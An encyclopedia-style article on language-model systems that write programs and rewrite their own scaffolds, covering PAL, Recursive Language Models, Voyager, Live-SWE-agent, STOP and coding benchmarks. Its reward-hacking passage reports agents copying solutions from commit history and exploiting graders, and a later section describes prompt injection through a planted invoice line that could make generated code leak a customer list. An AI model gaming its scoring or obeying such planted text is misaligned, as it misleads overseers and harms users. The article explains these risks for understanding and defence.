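# Language-model systems that write their own programs and rewrite their own code

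## What it means for a language-model system to rewrite itself

A self-modifying language-model system is software, built around a large language model, that makes lasting changes to its own code or to the model inside it. Programs that alter themselves are nearly as old as computers, but a language model can now read the source code of the system it runs in, propose a change, write it and have the system install it, without anyone having specified the change beforehand. For every such system, it matters how a change comes about and what decides whether it stays.

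### Model, interpreter and scaffold

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, of which there are often many billions. Because the model produces only text, other software has to act on what it writes. If a model writes a Python program to delete a file, the file remains until an interpreter, the software that executes a program and returns the result, runs it. An intermediate program is code that a model writes on the way to an answer and that an interpreter then runs.

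The scaffold is everything around the model that governs its use: the prompts, the tools the model may call, the stored memory, and the control code that determines what happens in what order. A scaffold can be very simple. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes one used to test models on programming tasks. It runs a loop in which the model issues one action, such as a command, then receives the output and a reminder of how many tokens it has left. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to feed any remembered information back in as text.

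In a survey of the field, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put this into a compact notation. An agent, meaning a system that takes actions towards a goal, is a pair

A = (θ, Σ)

where θ stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. They split the scaffold further, into Σ = (p, m, T, g): prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Outside the pair sits a short-lived state X, which holds the current conversation and any half-finished plans, and which the system normally discards when the task ends. Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own θ or Σ and that affects its later behaviour. A model that handles a spreadsheet better after six corrections in one chat has changed only X, and tomorrow it will need the corrections again.

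### Five things a system can write

A language-model system can write a program that it uses once or a tool that it keeps. It can also change its own scaffold, the procedure that edits the scaffold, or its weights. A small bookkeeping pipeline illustrates the differences. Each month, a script collects a company's new invoices, passes them to a language model and prompts it for the total due.

Language models can slip on long sums, so the model writes a little Python to do the adding. The core of it is a function that finds the amount on one invoice:

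```python
def invoice_total(text):
    return float(text.split("TOTAL DUE:")[1].split()[0])
```

The interpreter runs the program and returns the total, and the scaffold then discards the program. θ and Σ are unchanged. Next month the model will write the program again, perhaps a bit differently.

Now suppose the scaffold lets the model save files, and the model saves `invoice_total` in the folder from which the scaffold loads its tools at the start of every run. The pipeline becomes self-modifying at this step, because saving the file adds an invoice tool to T and every later run starts from a different Σ. If the model had saved the same text in a temporary folder that the scaffold empties each night, it would have modified nothing. Once the tool is in T, calling it next month is not a further modification. Ren and colleagues make the same distinction for what they call skills, saying that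 acquiring a routine that acts only on the task changes the agent, but using it later does not.

So far the system has added to its scaffold. It can also edit what is already there. The pipeline's control code contains this loop:

```python
total = 0
for text in invoices:
    total += invoice_total(text)
```

In April a supplier emails the same invoice twice, and the company pays it twice. Given the complaint and the source code, the model rewrites the middle line:

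```python
for text in set(invoices):
```

A Python set holds each item only once, so exact duplicates drop out. The change is to g, the control logic, which is what people usually mean by a system rewriting its own code. It is riskier than writing a throwaway program, because a bug in the loop spoils every month's total until somebody notices, instead of spoiling a single answer.

Something had to show the model that complaint and ask for a repair, perhaps another script whose prompt asks for one edit per error. If the system can also edit this script, so that it drafts three repairs and tests each on last year's invoices, it has changed how it makes all its later edits. Self-improvement is called recursive when the gains also increase the system's capacity to make further gains. Access to the editing procedure doesn't guarantee this, because the new procedure might be worse.

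Finally, a system can change its model's weights. A model cannot usefully write out new values for billions of weights, but it can produce examples or judgements that a training algorithm uses to update them, as in the SEAL system. Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slow, expensive and global in effect, and scaffold updates as faster and easier to undo.

All the lasting changes fit one formula, which the survey gives in a slightly longer form:

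Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁ … Aₜ, E(Aₜ, Cₜ))

E runs the agent in some context C and collects a signal, here the complaint about the double payment. U turns the signal into a change and installs it, which produces the next version of the agent. The formula does not specify how U should separate good changes from bad ones, a problem people were working on long before language models existed.

### From proof to testing

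In ordinary computing, the question of what it means for a program to rewrite itself hardly came up, because a programmer worked out each change in advance and the program only carried it out. The SSEC, which IBM demonstrated in January 1948, could treat its own instructions as data and alter them. Programmers of early computers used this technique to save memory. For example, a routine might overwrite its first instruction after one pass so that a set-up step never ran twice. The Linux kernel still patches its own code at start-up to suit the processor it is running on.

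EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, generated and tested new versions of its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

The Gödel machine takes the person out. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. It starts with two routines. One deals with the outside world by whatever mediocre method its programmer supplied, and the other searches for proofs. The machine also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what anyone knows of its environment, and a utility function u, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of its life at time T:

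u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

The proof searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the machine's code and an attempted proof about that program. The proof must show, in essence, that running the program now gives a higher expected utility, u, than leaving the code alone. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the program, which may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. It may even change the utility function, provided the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one.

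The machine must prove that switching to the new code now is better than leaving the old code alone. If it leaves the code alone, the search continues and might find a better rewrite later, so the proof must account for every alternative the search could still find. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that, given the utility function and consistent axioms, any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, and the machine can't get stuck with a small gain that blocks a larger one.

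The machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove to be worthwhile. Some are unprovable for the reasons Kurt Gödel identified in 1931, when he showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Others have proofs that would take more time or memory than the machine has. But Schmidhuber notes that, because the hardware and code are known, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worth the time spent on the change, whatever the exact utility.

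Systems built on language models are far from that favorable case. Even for the one-word edit to the invoice loop, a proof would need axioms about which suppliers send duplicates and whether two invoices with identical text can ever be separate debts. If the model also reads the messier invoices directly, the proof would need a theory that predicts from the weights what text the model will produce, and nobody has one. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which introduced a growing archive of self-edited agents, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out that adding a tool that seems useful may not help a coding agent, because a testing tool tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another. They judge formal proof impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, so they instead run the modified agent on a set of programming tasks and look at the score.

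Most later systems do the same. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) call this pattern evaluate-and-select and point out how much computation it takes, since trying M candidate agents on N tasks requires M × N runs. A validity check takes far less computation. It is a fixed test that a modified system still runs and keeps its required functions, and it doesn't measure how well the system performs.

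A proof would cover all future consequences that the axioms can express, whereas a test score covers only the tasks in the test set. Zhang and colleagues also explicitly assume that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks should be better at modifying itself. That's plausible, because editing one's own source code is a programming task, but it makes the approach depend heavily on the quality of the tests.

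### The coding benchmarks

Three benchmarks, sets of tasks with automatic marking, recur in experiments with self-editing coding agents. The best known is SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 and consists of resolved issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of an issue and the code from before the repair, and has to change the code. To succeed, the changed code must pass every hidden test, including some that the old code failed and others that it passed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that looked fair. OpenAI published these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

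Polyglot is smaller and less well known. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes it as 225 of the hardest exercises from Exercism, a site for learning to program, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Most require a new solution in a single file. The public leaderboard allows two attempts and shows the model its test results if the first fails. Zhang and colleagues allowed one attempt and never showed the model its results, so their scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

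SWE-bench Pro was released in September 2025 as a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, in which 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories, with reference solutions that average 107 lines across four files. They tried to keep the answers out of models' training data by taking the public problems from projects whose licences discourage commercial reuse, keeping another 858 problems private, and taking 276 from code they bought from start-ups. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public problems and 15.7% of the start-up ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of business code, though less exposure to that code in training may also have contributed.

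On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. Engineers audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that a model had trouble with. But the roughly 82 flawed problems they found make up about a sixth of the full 500, which is more than the 5–10% error rate Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

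OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that the models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of the original human repairs. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini could return the issue text and the exact fix. Unfair tests make contamination a bigger problem, because a model that has already seen the answer can pass them most easily. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark and no longer showed real gains in programming ability.

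Benchmark contamination is a smaller problem for self-editing agents, but it still matters. Most of these experiments keep the model's weights fixed, so the original agent and its later, edited version have had the same exposure to the answers, and training on the benchmark cannot by itself explain why the edited version scores higher. The edited scaffold might still raise the score by drawing out more of what the model has memorised. A gain on SWE-bench Verified is therefore better evidence than the absolute score, and it is stronger evidence if the agent also improves on tasks the model has not seen.

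OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks were broken. On those figures, the best-scoring model passed at least a third of the broken tasks. This is possible because some tasks count as broken when their tests are so thin that an incomplete repair passes. Independent testers have moved on too, and the index described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* uses none of the three benchmarks.

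### Reward hacking and sandboxes

A system can also raise its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement, which is called reward hacking. Suppose the bookkeeping pipeline keeps an edit whenever the resulting total matches the accountant's figure, and that figure is in a file the pipeline can read. An edited loop that opens the file and prints the figure will get a perfect score without adding anything up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro in mid-June 2026 after finding that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, the stored record of every past change to its code.

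The usual defence is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. Epoch AI runs each SWE-bench Verified task in a container, a sealed-off miniature operating system, with no network access, and deletes all project history after the date of the issue so that the model can't look up the human solution. The sandbox therefore protects the test as well as the computers outside it. If an agent can edit itself, the scoring code also has to be out of its reach, or it could raise its score by changing how its work is marked instead of improving the work.

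*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, had reviewers attack its tests in advance and added several layers of checks against shortcuts. In 13.8% of runs, agents still tried to exploit the environment or the program that graded their work.

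## Programs a model writes during a task: run once or kept for reuse

Researchers started using throwaway programs, like the one that adds up the invoices, in late 2022. At the time, language models could often plan the solution to a school maths problem but got the arithmetic wrong.

### Leaving the sums to the interpreter

The usual method for such problems was chain-of-thought prompting. A prompt contained a few worked examples with the reasoning spelled out in sentences, and the model imitated them, doing its arithmetic along the way. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, gave the model examples in which Python replaced the sentences. (PAL is short for program-aided language models.) In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, and the question is how much money remains. A program in this style looks like this:

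```python
dollars_at_start = 23
bagels = 5
price_per_bagel = 3
spent = bagels * price_per_bagel
answer = dollars_at_start - spent
```

The interpreter returns 8. The examples in the prompt leave out the final answers, so the model writes only the program and Python computes the answer.

Most of the experiments used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 65.6% with chain-of-thought prompting and 72.0% with PAL. The gap is small partly because the arithmetic is easy. Half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues made a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Chain of thought fell to 23.1%, while PAL fell only to 61.2%. Gao and colleagues also compared 25 pairs of chain-of-thought answers by hand. In 16 pairs, the reasoning was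 nearly identical for the easy and hard versions, so the large numbers had mostly caused errors in calculation rather than in planning.

GSM-Hard may slightly overstate PAL's accuracy, because the researchers produced most of its answer key by running PAL's own programs with the new numbers. If a program had reached the right answer to the original question by luck, its answer to the new question would go into the key as correct. The researchers checked 25 programs and found no errors, so such cases probably explain little of PAL's 38-point lead.

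The improvement comes mostly from running the program in an interpreter, not from writing it. When the model had to work out the program's result itself, its GSM8K score dropped to 23.2%, barely above the 19.7% it got by answering immediately. Variable names also affect the score. Replacing names like `bagels` with single letters cut it from 71.8% to 59.0%, which is worse than chain of thought, even though both versions run identically in Python.

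In the same month, Chen, Ma and colleagues published nearly the same idea in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (2022) and tested it on company accounts as well as school problems. Codex's average score over seven datasets rose from 56.7% with chain of thought to 68.9% with programs. The gain was largest on financial questions, where the figures run into the millions. On FinQA, one of the financial datasets, the score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%, even though small rounding errors were allowed in the chain-of-thought answers.

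Programs also help with repetition. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting fifty in a row right is about half a percent, whereas a Python loop of a few lines does the fiftieth addition as reliably as the first. A calculator alone helps less than a full program. When Chen and colleagues used one to correct the arithmetic in chain-of-thought answers, the GSM8K score rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% for full programs.

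### A correct program for the wrong problem

Running a program avoids arithmetic slips, but it doesn't check whether the program describes the right problem. A program that subtracts the wrong year's revenue still runs without an error and returns an exact number. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on numerical questions about financial tables and text. In 47% of them, the program used wrong values, for instance by taking a figure from the wrong place in the table. In 33%, only the logic was wrong, and 15% had both faults. In the remaining 5%, they thought the model's answer was correct.

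One question in GSM-Hard is accidentally impossible. The original describes a rink with 75 bumper cars, of which 12 are red. There are two fewer green cars than red ones and three times as many blue as green, and the remaining 23 are yellow. The hard version changes the 12 to 9,318,738 but leaves the total at 75. With chain-of-thought prompting, Codex answered that there were −55,828,829 yellow cars, which is wrong even as arithmetic. The interpreter would give −46,593,607, which is arithmetically correct, but a person would probably notice that the question no longer makes sense and reread it.

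Models also have to be good enough at programming to benefit from PAL. With `text-davinci-001`, an older OpenAI model, chain of thought solved 26.5% of GSM8K problems and PAL solved 8.6%. With that model's successor, PAL scored higher than chain of thought.

### Recursive Language Models

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, place both methods in the period from 2022 to 2023, when researchers got models to use tools through prompts alone. Developers then began training models to use tools. As models got better at programming, researchers also found uses for intermediate programs beyond calculation, such as reading.

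A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, about 272,000 tokens for GPT-5, and its answers often get worse well before the window is full. One common remedy is compaction, in which the model summarises earlier text whenever space runs short, but the summary may omit a detail the model needs later. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) instead keeps the text outside the model.

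The scaffold, called an RLM, opens a Python session and stores the entire input in a variable, `context`. The model is told how long the variable is and how to access it, then writes code to inspect it. The interpreter runs the code, and the scaffold returns only a shortened version of the printed output, so that a large printout can't fill the model's context window. This repeats until the model declares an answer.

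The session also contains a function, `llm_query`, that sends text to a language model and returns the reply. Because it's an ordinary function, the model can put it in a loop and make hundreds of calls with a few lines of code. The replies go into variables, which the program can sort, count or join. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the model could write in a single response.

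"Recursive" here means that a language model calls a language model. It does not refer to recursive self-improvement, because the weights and the scaffold are unchanged when the session ends.

For example, in one run GPT-5 had to find the winner of a beauty pageant in a collection of 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. The question described a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, a township festival named after the stew, and a pageant held in the festival's thirteenth year, but it never named the event.

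GPT-5 began by writing a keyword search that printed the text around each match. Some of its keywords came straight from the question, such as "festival" and "beauty pageant". Others came from what it already knew, including "dinengdeng", the name of a Filipino stew, and "La Union", a province in the Philippines. The search took 0.16 seconds and turned up a promising article, `context[6]`. In simplified form, the next piece of code was:

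```python
article = context[6]
answer6 = llm_query("Who won the pageant?\n" + article)
print(answer6)
```

The reply indicated that the winner was Maria Dalmacio. GPT-5 then made two more calls. The first checked the article to confirm the year, the anniversary and the winner's full name, Maria Camille Dalmacio. The second removed the middle name because the question asked only for first and last names. The answer was correct, and the run cost $0.079. The model directing the search had read only a tiny part of the collection.

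The benefit depends on how much of the input matters. Three of the task sets that Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used show this. In BrowseComp-Plus, a few documents hold the answer to each question, as with the one about the pageant. In OOLONG, the model must sort a long list of trivia questions by type and then give statistics about them, so nearly every line matters. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must find every pair of users whose questions meet some condition, so nearly every pair of lines matters. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task where the researchers reported it. In the RLM rows, GPT-5 writes the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answers any calls.

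| Method | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0.0 (input too long) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| GPT-5 with compaction | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| RLM without model calls | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM with model calls | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
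| OpenCode, input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Code, input in a file | 84.0 ($2.03) | 48.0 ($0.98) | 6.5 ($2.99) |

OpenCode and Claude Code are general coding agents, running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 respectively in this comparison. On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenCode beat the RLM when the documents were in a file, but scored zero when the same documents were put directly into its prompt. So for finding a small piece of information in a very large body of text, most of the gain comes from keeping the text out of the model's prompt, which systems other than the RLM can also do.

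Calling models from inside the code matters more when the task depends on the meaning of every line. A keyword search can't reliably tell a question about a person from a question about a place. On OOLONG-Pairs, the two coding agents scored very low, while the RLM scored 58.0. Its score rose to 76.0 when the researchers let the called models open sessions and make their own calls, up to three levels deep.

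The cost of RLM runs varied widely. The median run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer raised the average above that median. Qwen3-Coder, an open model the researchers also tested, made so many calls that they added a warning to its prompt. Without the warning, it could make thousands of calls for a basic task.

Qwen3-Coder also failed an OOLONG-Pairs question after computing the answer in its first step, where it classified the entries, selected the qualifying users and stored the list of pairs in a variable. It then checked the list and rebuilt it five times with new calls. Finally, it generated a wrong answer directly instead of returning the variable. The run cost $1.12. Deeper recursion often hurt this model's performance, because the model made more syntax errors than GPT-5 and each additional level required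 more code, which created more chances for error.

RLMs can also solve problems that require long reasoning rather than long inputs. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many dependent steps, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% as an RLM, but its score on the mathematical problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. With added instructions to split each problem into parts, send the parts to other model calls and do no mathematics in Python, it scored 65.6% overall and 32.0% on mathematics. This nearly reverses PAL's division of labour, since the program keeps track of the steps and the models do the arithmetic. Models had become much better at arithmetic since 2022, and keeping track of a long chain of results was now harder for them than the arithmetic.

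### Voyager and its skill library

An RLM discards its programs when the session ends. Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is an agent that keeps the programs it writes. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. Voyager's programs control its character in the game. GPT-4 writes these programs, and its weights never change. The only lasting change is to a skill library, a growing store of code in the scaffold, which makes Voyager an early example of self-modification.

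To create a skill, GPT-4 first proposes a task that suits the character's possessions, surroundings and past successes, such as crafting a stone shovel, and then writes a function to do it. The scaffold runs the function in the game and gives GPT-4 the result, which may be a message from the game, for example that the character needs two more planks, or an error from the interpreter. GPT-4 once tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and after the error it wrote a function for a wooden axe.

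A program that runs without errors enters Voyager's library only if a separate GPT-4 call judges that it achieved its task. This call receives the task and the character's current state, and suggests a correction if the program failed. If the task is still not achieved after four rounds, Voyager moves on and may try it again later.

To store a skill, the scaffold has the cheaper GPT-3.5 write a description of the program. Another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the scaffold stores the program under that embedding. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts general advice on how to approach it. The scaffold combines this advice with feedback from the game, embeds the result, and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. It adds their code to GPT-4's prompt so that the new program can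 call them. A function for fighting zombies might therefore help with fighting spiders, and a later skill can combine several earlier ones.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents Wang and colleagues adapted to Minecraft. Without its library of saved programs, it kept pace at first and then levelled off. Wooden and stone tools took about as many rounds with the library as without it, but iron tools took 21 rounds with it and 29 without. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three attempts with the library and in none without it. These results are consistent with old skills being valuable for building harder ones, though one success in three attempts is weak evidence.

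In a better test, the character started in a new world with an empty inventory and had to complete tasks it had not seen before. Voyager could use its library from the old world. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds in successful attempts.

| Task | With the library | Without the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3 succeeded) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
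| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

Voyager's library saved work on every task, though Voyager nearly always succeeded without it. The library also helped another agent, AutoGPT, which failed all twelve of its attempts at these tasks on its own but succeeded in four with the library. Programs are easy to share between agents because any agent that can call the same functions can run them.

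When the researchers removed GPT-4's verdict on whether a program had worked, the number of items fell by 73%, partly because Voyager also uses the verdict to determine when to move on to a new task. The checking model was sometimes wrong. For example, it failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as proof that the character had beaten a spider. At worst, this kind of error keeps a good skill out of the library. Approving a bad skill would do more damage, since later programs may call it. The verdict also covers only one task in one situation, so a skill that worked beside a forest may fail where there are no trees.

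### Live-SWE-agent

Voyager could explore its game at leisure, but an agent that repairs software has a particular bug to fix. In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such an agent could make tools for a bug while working on it. They started from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines in which the model's only tool is a shell, the program that runs typed commands. They kept its control loop and changed only the text the model reads. The opening prompt explains how to create a tool, and after every command the model receives a short instruction to review its work and consider whether a new tool would help.

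A tool here is a script that the model saves to a file and then runs like any other command. Many tools are improved versions of existing shell commands. The standard command for replacing text, `sed`, exits without an error even if the text isn't in the file, so a model may continue as if it had fixed a line that it never changed. One editing tool that the agent wrote prints a warning in that case. A search tool skips irrelevant folders, shows the lines around each match and stops after twenty results, which saves space in the context window.

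Other tools make sense for only one project. While repairing Open Library, an online library catalogue, the agent wrote a script to display MARC files, which store catalogue records in a format that is hard to read raw. Xia and colleagues argue that nobody could have supplied this tool in advance, because the need for it becomes clear only partway through the job. They also argue that a scaffold with every conceivable tool would confuse the model.

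Making tools raised the scores of all four models tested on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's score rose from 70.6% to 75.4%, while its average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 74.2% to 77.4%. On the public part of SWE-bench Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 45.8% of problems, compared with 43.6% using SWE-agent, a scaffold of nearly 7,000 lines with human-designed file tools. These were leading results in November 2025.

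To find out which part of the change mattered, the researchers ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 50 of the problems. It solved 62% without tool-making, 64% when only the opening prompt mentioned tools, and 76% with the repeated question after each step. It made nearly as many tools with the opening prompt alone (2.9 per problem) as with the repeated question (3.3), so the researchers think the repeated question led to tools that suited the problem better. That's plausible, but the 14-point gain amounts to only seven problems, and on the full benchmark the same model gained less than five points.

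Weak models got worse, as with PAL. The score of GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the test, dropped from 44% to 14%. It failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. The reminder that helped Claude apparently made GPT-5-nano more likely to stray from the task.

Xia and colleagues also compared their agent, Live-SWE-agent, with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which edits its own code over many rounds before the test. On 60 problems, Live-SWE-agent solved 65.0% and the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 53.3%. The Darwin Gödel Machine also needed 1,231 hours of preparation, which Live-SWE-agent did not. But the agents began from different scaffolds, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of tool-making alone.

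The Live-SWE-agent paper describes its agent as evolving itself on the fly. The agent does change the set of actions available to it while working on a problem, but it starts the next problem with only the bare shell again, so it does not modify itself under the definition used here. The paper lists saving useful tools for later tasks as future work.

### Planted instructions and stored faults

When a scaffold runs whatever code a model writes, that code has all the permissions of the session. A mistake can delete a file or send it to a stranger, whereas a person would still have to act on a chatbot's mistake. The model also bases its code on text it has read, some of which may come from people who want to harm its user.

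Suppose a dishonest supplier adds a sentence to an invoice asking the bookkeeping pipeline's model for a copy of the company's customer list. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the pipeline's instructions and the invoice as one stretch of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from data. If the model only reports totals, the worst outcome is probably a strange report. If it writes programs, and the interpreter that runs them can reach both the customer list and the internet, one of those programs could send the supplier the list without anyone at the company requesting it.

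Where planted text is stored makes some difference to whether a model acts on it. An RLM's input is a string in a Python variable, which does nothing until code uses it. The model that writes the code sees a planted sentence only if it appears in a search result or in a reply from one of the called models. With one level of calls, the models that read the pieces can only return text, but with more levels they have their own interpreters, and a planted sentence may reach a model that can act on it directly. These points are inferred from the design. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab measured accuracy, cost and running time but not resistance to planted text, and they describe how best to build guardrails for RLMs as "highly underexplored".

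The obvious defence is to limit what the code can do. In 2022, Chen and colleagues stopped a model's programs from importing any additional modules because they worried it might write a command to delete a directory. This works for word problems, as they point out, but may be too strict for other tasks. It would severely limit Live-SWE-agent, which works by writing and running scripts. A sandbox is more practical for such an agent, but it can't protect anything the task requires inside it, such as the books a bookkeeping agent works on.

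Problems in a program last longer when the program is kept for reuse. If a sentence planted in an invoice influences a tool the model writes, and the scaffold saves that tool, deleting the invoice no longer helps. The tool will still run next month on invoices from honest suppliers. An ordinary bug can persist the same way. A check like Voyager's would not necessarily catch either problem, since it tests whether the program achieved its task, not what else the program did. A faulty skill can then be among the five that the library retrieves, and GPT-4 may build new skills on it.

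A flawed saved program does little harm in Minecraft, but Wang and colleagues note that controlling physical robots would require additional safety constraints. Later experiments have measured vulnerabilities in the tools that agents collect for more ordinary work. Live-SWE-agent currently avoids carrying such flaws into later tasks because it discards every tool when a task ends. Its developers propose saving tools, which would require someone to decide which ones are safe to reuse.

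## The Self-Taught Optimizer, a code improver applied to itself

Voyager can add skills to its library, but the code that prompts GPT-4, checks its programs and chooses which skills to load stays as its developers wrote it. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite this kind of code, called a scaffold. They reasoned that designing a good scaffold for a given model and set of problems is an optimisation problem, so a program that uses a model to improve code could work on its own code.

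### The improver and its score

STOP starts from an improver, a program that takes another program and a score function and returns a better program. In symbols,

s′ = I(u, s, L)

where s is the existing program, u the score function, L the language model and s′ the new program, which should score much higher than s. In the bookkeeping pipeline, s could be the loop that adds up the invoices, and u the fraction of last year's monthly totals that the loop gets right.

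The improver receives u in two forms. One is a function it can run to get a score. The other is a text description, usually the main part of the function's source code, which goes into the model's prompt. When the researchers used a plain English description instead, the model proposed fewer substantial changes.

They wrote the first improver, I₀, by hand and kept it simple. Without the details, it looks like this:

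```python
def improve(program, score, model):
    prompt = ("Improve this program:\n" + program +
              "\nThis function will score it:\n" + score.text)
    candidates = model.ask(prompt, copies=5)
    return max(candidates, key=score)
```

The full prompt also describes the model as an expert at optimising algorithms and calls for a creative idea followed by code. Because the model's output is partly random, five copies of the same prompt produce five different programs. The improver scores each one and returns the best.

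Nothing prevents the improver from taking its own source code as s, provided there is a score for improvers. Zelikman and colleagues score an improver by its results on ordinary tasks. Given a collection D of these downstream tasks, each with its own score function and starting program, they define the meta-utility

û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

which is the average score of the programs that the improver returns. Each round then makes a new improver from the old one:

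Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

In the first round, I₀ receives its own source code as the program to improve and û as the score function. It sends both to the model. The description of û reveals that the score is an average over tasks, but not what the tasks are, so the model can't simply write the answer to one of them into the new improver. Suppose the model returns five rewritten improvers. To score the first, û runs it on every task in D. For each task, the candidate calls the model, collects new programs and returns the best one it finds. The candidate's score is the average score of the programs it returns. û scores the other four in the same way, and I₀ returns the improver with the highest score, which becomes I₁. In the second round, I₁ does the rewriting, using whatever search method the model gave it.

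This testing takes about 3,000 GPT-4 calls per round. One published version of the scoring code allows 25 evaluations of û, each with five trials, and lets the candidate request up to 25 responses per trial, for a maximum of 25 × 5 × 25 = 3,125 responses. The researchers consider this an investment because the finished improver can then work on many tasks at a much lower cost.

The loop installs whatever the current improver returns, with no outside check on whether to keep the change. I₀ compares the new candidates only with each other, so if all five are worse than the old version, the best of them still replaces it. The model can rewrite this selection rule, since it is part of the improver's code, but it can't rewrite û.

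The meta-utility is a stand-in for what the researchers ultimately care about, an improver's expected score ū(I) on new tasks of the same kind. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by less than

ε = √((l ln k + ln(1/δ)) / n)

for every improver up to l characters long, where k is the number of characters in the alphabet and n is the number of tasks, drawn independently. The improver with the best û is then within 2ε of the best possible ū. The theorem needs an enormous number of tasks, however. For improvers of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 100, bringing ε down to ten percentage points takes about 460,000 of them. The main experiment used five copies of a single task, so its evidence has to come from tests on fresh problems.

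### Learning parity with noise

That task was learning parity with noise. A string of ten bits is labelled 1 if it has an odd number of ones in a fixed, hidden subset of positions, and 0 if it has an even number. If the hidden positions are the second and fifth, a string starting 11100 is labelled 1 and a string starting 01001 is labelled 0. A program gets 100 labelled strings, a few of them mislabelled, and has to predict the labels of 20 more, where guessing scores 50%.

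Computer scientists conjecture that no practical method exists for long strings. But ten positions have only 1,024 subsets, so a program can try them all and keep the one that fits the most labels. The researchers chose the puzzle because answers are quick to score and because it is fairly obscure, so the model is less likely to have seen many solutions online.

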